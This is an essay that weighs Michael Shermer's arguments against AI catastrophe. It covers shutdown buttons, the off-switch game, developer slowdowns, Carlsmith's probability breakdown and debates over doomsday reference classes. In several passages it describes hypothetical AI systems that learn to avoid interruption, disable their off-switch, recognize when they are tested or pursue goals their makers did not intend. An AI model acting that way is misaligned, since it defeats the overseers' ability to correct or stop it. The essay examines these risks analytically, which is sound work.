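In 2017 Shermer quoted Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, who suggested that people would notice a dangerous AI and turn the computers off. Shermer also mentioned a "big red button" that Google's DeepMind had developed for this purpose. The button was a piece of mathematics that Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford published in 2016 as *Safely Interruptible Agents*.

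Orseau and Armstrong wanted to stop a machine from learning to avoid interruptions. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or get more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors even on dry days. An agent is safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without any interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, is already safely interruptible. It values each action as if the best available action will come next, even when a different one did. A similar method called Sarsa learns from the action that did come next, including during interruptions, so it needs a small change. They also showed how to make an idealized agent safely interruptible in a much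 wider range of environments.

The proofs assume that pressing the button overrides whatever the agent would have done. The result for Q-learning also assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, and it describes what the agent learns in the long run. It therefore removes one way training could teach a machine to resist, but it doesn't cover a machine that already understands the button and has its own reason to disable it.

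Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took up that problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which asks when a machine would want to leave its switch alone. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The values of the three choices are:

- Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
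- Switching itself off: 0.
- Deferring to a person who always judges correctly: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot gains 4 by deferring, because the person blocks the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. The robot leaves the switch alone because it is uncertain whether the action is good. If it were certain the action was good, acting and deferring would both be worth 10, so it would gain nothing by deferring.

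The result is weaker if the person makes mistakes. If the person judges wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth 8 − 12*e*, which is better than acting at once only when *e* is below one third. That threshold is high, but it falls as the robot becomes more confident. At 99% confidence that the action is good, a person who is wrong 2% of the time is no longer worth consulting. A very capable AI could easily be that confident, sometimes with good reason. The calculation also assumes that the robot is trying to maximize what is good for the person; if it has some other goal, the person's judgement is only an obstacle to that goal.

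Graves concluded in 2017 that people can't rely on shutdown buttons or patches after the fact. He compared a superintelligence to a distant space probe, which engineers can repair by radio only while its antenna and update software still work. When Shermer says people would have time to reprogram a wayward AI, he assumes that it would still accept the new program.

Switching a machine off is the last resort, and Shermer's better idea is to build in checks at each stage. Some AI company leaders now want something similar. Kaplan describes a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for laboratories to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given outside evaluators access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave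 six METR staff access like that of employees, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators.

Anthropic has also slowed down a little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so people acted before they had to, as Shermer said they would.

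The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, and the delay doesn't apply to any other company. Six weeks of security work could still help more than the three days, if the work succeeds. But the estimate counts against an argument that depends on people being able to slow down once they see trouble.

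OpenAI's conduct in September is a worse sign. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules just as the company described how AI was speeding up its research. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports his view that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed. OpenAI had released a GPT-6 model three days earlier. Shermer assumes that developers who see a danger ahead will slow down, but a company that slows down alone may fall behind, so it can see the danger and still keep going.

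In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a stronger gradualist case than Shermer's. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect people and organizations to be slow to change how they work, which has to happen before AI can have most of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence.

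Todd's scorecard supports them on the economy. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none, even though AI advanced much further in mathematics than almost anyone predicted. Faster AI progress weakens Shermer's argument, but theirs is consistent with every number in Todd's table.

The argument from slow adoption is weakest when applied to the AI companies, which don't wait for anybody else to adopt their products. By September, The Next Web reports, OpenAI's research organization was getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day of human work. If an AI became dangerous inside a laboratory, slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not help much. Slow adoption does give people time to prepare for harms from ordinary use, and Kapoor and his co-authors want them to use that time to reform institutions and make society more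 resilient.

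## Whether the disaster scenario is too improbable to fear

Shermer could be wrong about both motives and pace and still be right that a catastrophe is very unlikely. The first reason he gave in his 2017 column was a sentence from Alan Winfield. As Shermer quotes it, people will have a problem only if five things happen:

1. People build an AI equal to a human.
2. That AI comes to understand fully how it works.
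3. It succeeds in improving itself into a superintelligence.
4. The superintelligence starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

### The chain of ifs

A scenario like this comes true only if several conditions are all met. Its probability is that of the first condition, multiplied by that of the second given the first, and so on. Five conditions at 50% each give about 3%, while five at 90% each give about 59%. Counting the conditions is therefore little help in estimating the probability, and Shermer never says how likely he thinks any of the five is.

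The word "given" matters most for the last condition, that people fail to unplug the dangerous computer. This fifth condition applies only if the first four already hold, so the computer is a superintelligence that has begun taking resources. Such a failure sounds absurd, but anyone who estimates its chance by thinking about ordinary computers will probably underestimate it.

The second condition may not belong on the list. A reader named Simon commented under Shermer's column that it would be hard to hide from a human-level AI how it works, which makes the first two conditions practically one. The AI also might not need full understanding. Engineers improve neural networks that they only partly understand, and coding agents already do some of that work at OpenAI. If each condition has a 50% chance, dropping the second doubles the combined probability to about 6%.

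Matthew Graves answered Shermer by name in the same issue of Skeptic. He accepts that a combination of events can't be likelier than any one of them, and that vivid details can make a story seem likelier than it is. But he replies that he is predicting an outcome that could come about in many ways. Better algorithms, faster hardware or copying what brain scans reveal could each be enough to produce human-level AI.

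Suppose there are three such routes, each with a 30% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.7³, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. If they succeed or fail together, that chance is only 30%. Graves's routes overlap considerably. For example, today's language models came from better algorithms and more hardware together, so those two routes were never really separate.

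Alternative routes to disaster don't remove the need to multiply probabilities either. Graves describes several ways to build a superintelligence and several ways to give it the wrong goal, but a disaster requires both, and people must also lose control. For that last stage, he relies on his doubts about shutdown buttons. If each of the three stages had a 30% chance, the product would be under 3%. If each stage could happen in three independent ways, each with a 30% chance, the product would be about 28%. Graves is therefore right that a single list of ifs can make a disaster look much less likely than it is.

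People who worry about AI have done this multiplication themselves. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the danger into six premises about the years up to 2070 and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AIs that plan strategically and outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
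| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

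In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. He is not very confident in these numbers, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He shares some of Shermer's suspicion. He writes that visions of the future of this type "will generally be wrong", and that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. But he still finds the risk "disturbingly substantive". The first two premises look much more likely to be true in late 2026 than they did in 2021. Setting both to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged gives an estimate of about 10%.

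A long list of premises can lower an estimate by itself because, as Carlsmith notes, people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. The forecaster Eli Lifland also objects, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as the thing that needs explaining. Lifland thinks it better to ask how people would reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Safety then becomes the outcome that requires several things to go right. People might have to find a way to give AIs the right goals, get every leading developer to use it, and keep it working as the systems improve. If each step had a 90% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed would be about 73%.

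Breaking any outcome into steps tends to make it look unlikely. Carlsmith tried stating his premises the other way round and still put safety at about 95%, but he admits he was used to thinking in the original terms.

### The record of failed prophecies

Shermer's 2017 column ends with the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". For predictions of human extinction, the rate could only be zero, because nobody would be alive to record a success. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people therefore systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that destroy all observers occur. Max Tegmark and Bostrom had similarly argued in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that however common such catastrophes are, survivors will always find that their planet is still there.

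The record of failed prophecies has some value as evidence. Suppose each of fifty prophecies of extinction had a 10% chance of coming true. The chance of surviving all fifty would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one percent. Humanity did survive, so either it was very lucky or the prophecies were much less likely to come true than that.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, defends this kind of reasoning by imagining a Martian who studies volcanic eruptions on Earth. The eruptions do not endanger her, so she could have seen one end life there. She finds that none did and infers that fatal eruptions are rare. A person on Earth who knows the same history has the same evidence, except that he also knows he is the Earthling, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. Thomas seems right about this, so Shermer may count survival as evidence for his view.

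How much the record of failed doomsday prophecies counts against the one about AI depends on how many there are and how closely they resemble it. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). After fifty failed prophecies, the next one therefore has a 1/52 chance of coming true, or about 2%, which is not negligible when the outcome is the end of the world. By the same rule, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the next fifty comes true.

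Laplace's rule assumes that every underlying rate of success seemed equally likely at the start. That greatly overstates most prophets' chances of being right, so 2% is too high for the next preacher who announces a date. The rule also assumes that the trials are alike. A date worked out from scripture has little in common with a forecast about a technology that companies are now building, so fifty failures of the first kind are weak evidence about the second.

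Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, looked for better comparisons by collecting sets of past events that an AI takeover or extinction might resemble. The admittedly rough estimates put the degree of control AI could be expected to gain over the world far above the odds of human extinction. The difference matters because an existential threat need not involve extinction. History has many examples of groups losing power to more capable ones. It offers less guidance on human extinction because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species*, that would require events that are either historically very improbable or unprecedented.

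Scott Alexander attacks a looser version of the argument in "Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument", a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Someone had argued online that people once feared coffee, that coffee turned out to be safe, and that AI will therefore be safe too. Alexander replies that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded gasoline and global warming until these had hurt many people. He says anyone who wants to use false alarms as a rule of thumb must first show that they are more common than ignored dangers. It also matters how the person found the example, because someone who goes looking for a false alarm will find one however rare they are. Alexander adds that coffee is a poor example, because kings and queens feared that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did organize in them.

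Much of this doesn't address Shermer's argument, which is about apocalypses. Tobacco, for example, has killed many people without ending the world. Alexander does consider doomsday predictions, and answers that prophecies of mass death have sometimes come true, but mass death is still different from everyone dying.

Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives the example of a patient who wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it, the patient takes it anyway, and nothing bad happens. If the patient keeps raising the dose, a doctor who warns against each increase will be wrong every time until a dose causes harm. Similarly, a 2023 open letter asked developers to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4, but they have since trained many, and humanity has survived. That is good evidence that those models were not an existential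 threat, but much weaker evidence about a system that can do things none of them could.

The record of failed prophecies justifies a low starting estimate for any prediction of doom made without evidence. Shermer can fairly ask for evidence of the particular danger, as people would ask an astronomer for an asteroid's orbit. But once the astronomer has calculated the orbit, the failure of old prophecies is no reason to dismiss it.

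### Whether the scenario refutes itself

In 2024, Shermer adopted Pinker's argument that doom scenarios refute themselves. Pinker argues that they require people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but careless enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. He says they also require an AI that can rewire brains but wreaks havoc through what he calls, in the passage that Skeptic reproduces, "elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

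Gifted people build things that go badly wrong. The paper on AI risks that Shermer recommends in the same essay mentions Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Challenger space shuttle. It also warns that competition could push companies and nations to "cede control" to AI, the mistake Pinker thinks such gifted people would not make.

Competition can give each company good reason to rush even when rushing is foolish for the group. Suppose ten companies each plan to release a system with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. The combined risk is about 9.6%. A company that holds back gives up all its income from the system but lowers the combined risk only to about 8.6%. Carlsmith adds that companies sacrifice even more by being cautious if safe methods are expensive or make a system less capable.

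People could also hand over control gradually. As Graves points out in Skeptic, the better a system's decisions become, the more its owner gains by letting it decide without human involvement. Companies test their systems along the way, but a capable model may recognize when it is being tested.

In the other half of his argument, Pinker treats understanding an intention as the same as pursuing it. People who drink diet cola may know that humans evolved a sweet tooth because sugar supplied energy, but knowing this doesn't make them want the calories. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI whose goal is to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent won't make it try to win, even after it has learned what people mean by "good".

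Pinker's objection works against some of the stories. Torres's self-driving car, which ruins its passenger's trip because nobody mentioned comfort, makes the kind of blunder Pinker describes. Current language models are fairly good at working out what people mean by a request, and a superintelligence is unlikely to be worse at it. But the objection doesn't address an AI that understands what its makers want and pursues something else because of how they trained it.

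### The precautionary principle

Shermer expects his opponents to invoke the precautionary principle. In his version, if something could do great harm to many people, skeptics have to prove that it won't, even when there is no evidence of danger. He objects in Skeptic that it is hard to prove a negative, that the principle causes unnecessary alarm, and that halting AI research would delay medicines and other benefits.

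The objections about proof and delay succeed against that principle. Nobody can prove that a new technology will never do great harm. The principle would even forbid a pause, since a pause might lead to many deaths and nobody can prove that it won't. The objection about alarm is weaker, because alarm is unnecessary only if there is no serious danger, and the two sides disagree about whether there is.

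But people who worry about AI don't need this principle. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, gives a simpler rule for any hazardous activity: the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price thinks well-qualified commentators on AI have overlooked this. His rule doesn't put the burden of proof on either side, but it requires some idea of the probability, and Winfield's "improbable" could mean one in five or one in a billion.

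Winfield (2014), in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, warns against dwelling on one possibility. He argues that if someone described enough nightmares that might follow from faster-than-light travel, people would want to stop the research and would forget about climate change. The warning is fair, because anyone can invent a disaster with enormous stakes, and Alexander concedes in his coffee post that nobody has a good theory of when a probability is too small to act on. But 5% is not a tiny probability, and known physics appears to rule out faster-than-light travel, whereas human brains show that matter can be intelligent.

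Shermer's point about delay still matters, because delaying AI can also lead to deaths. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. If we count only people alive today, a one-year delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, and a twenty-year delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk by more than 1.5 points.

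Those thresholds are low for anyone who accepts an estimate like Carlsmith's. But a delay meets them only if it reduces the risk by that much, however large the risk is to begin with. If rivals carried on developing AI, or nobody used the time to make it safer, each year of delay would lead to 6 million deaths without reducing the risk.
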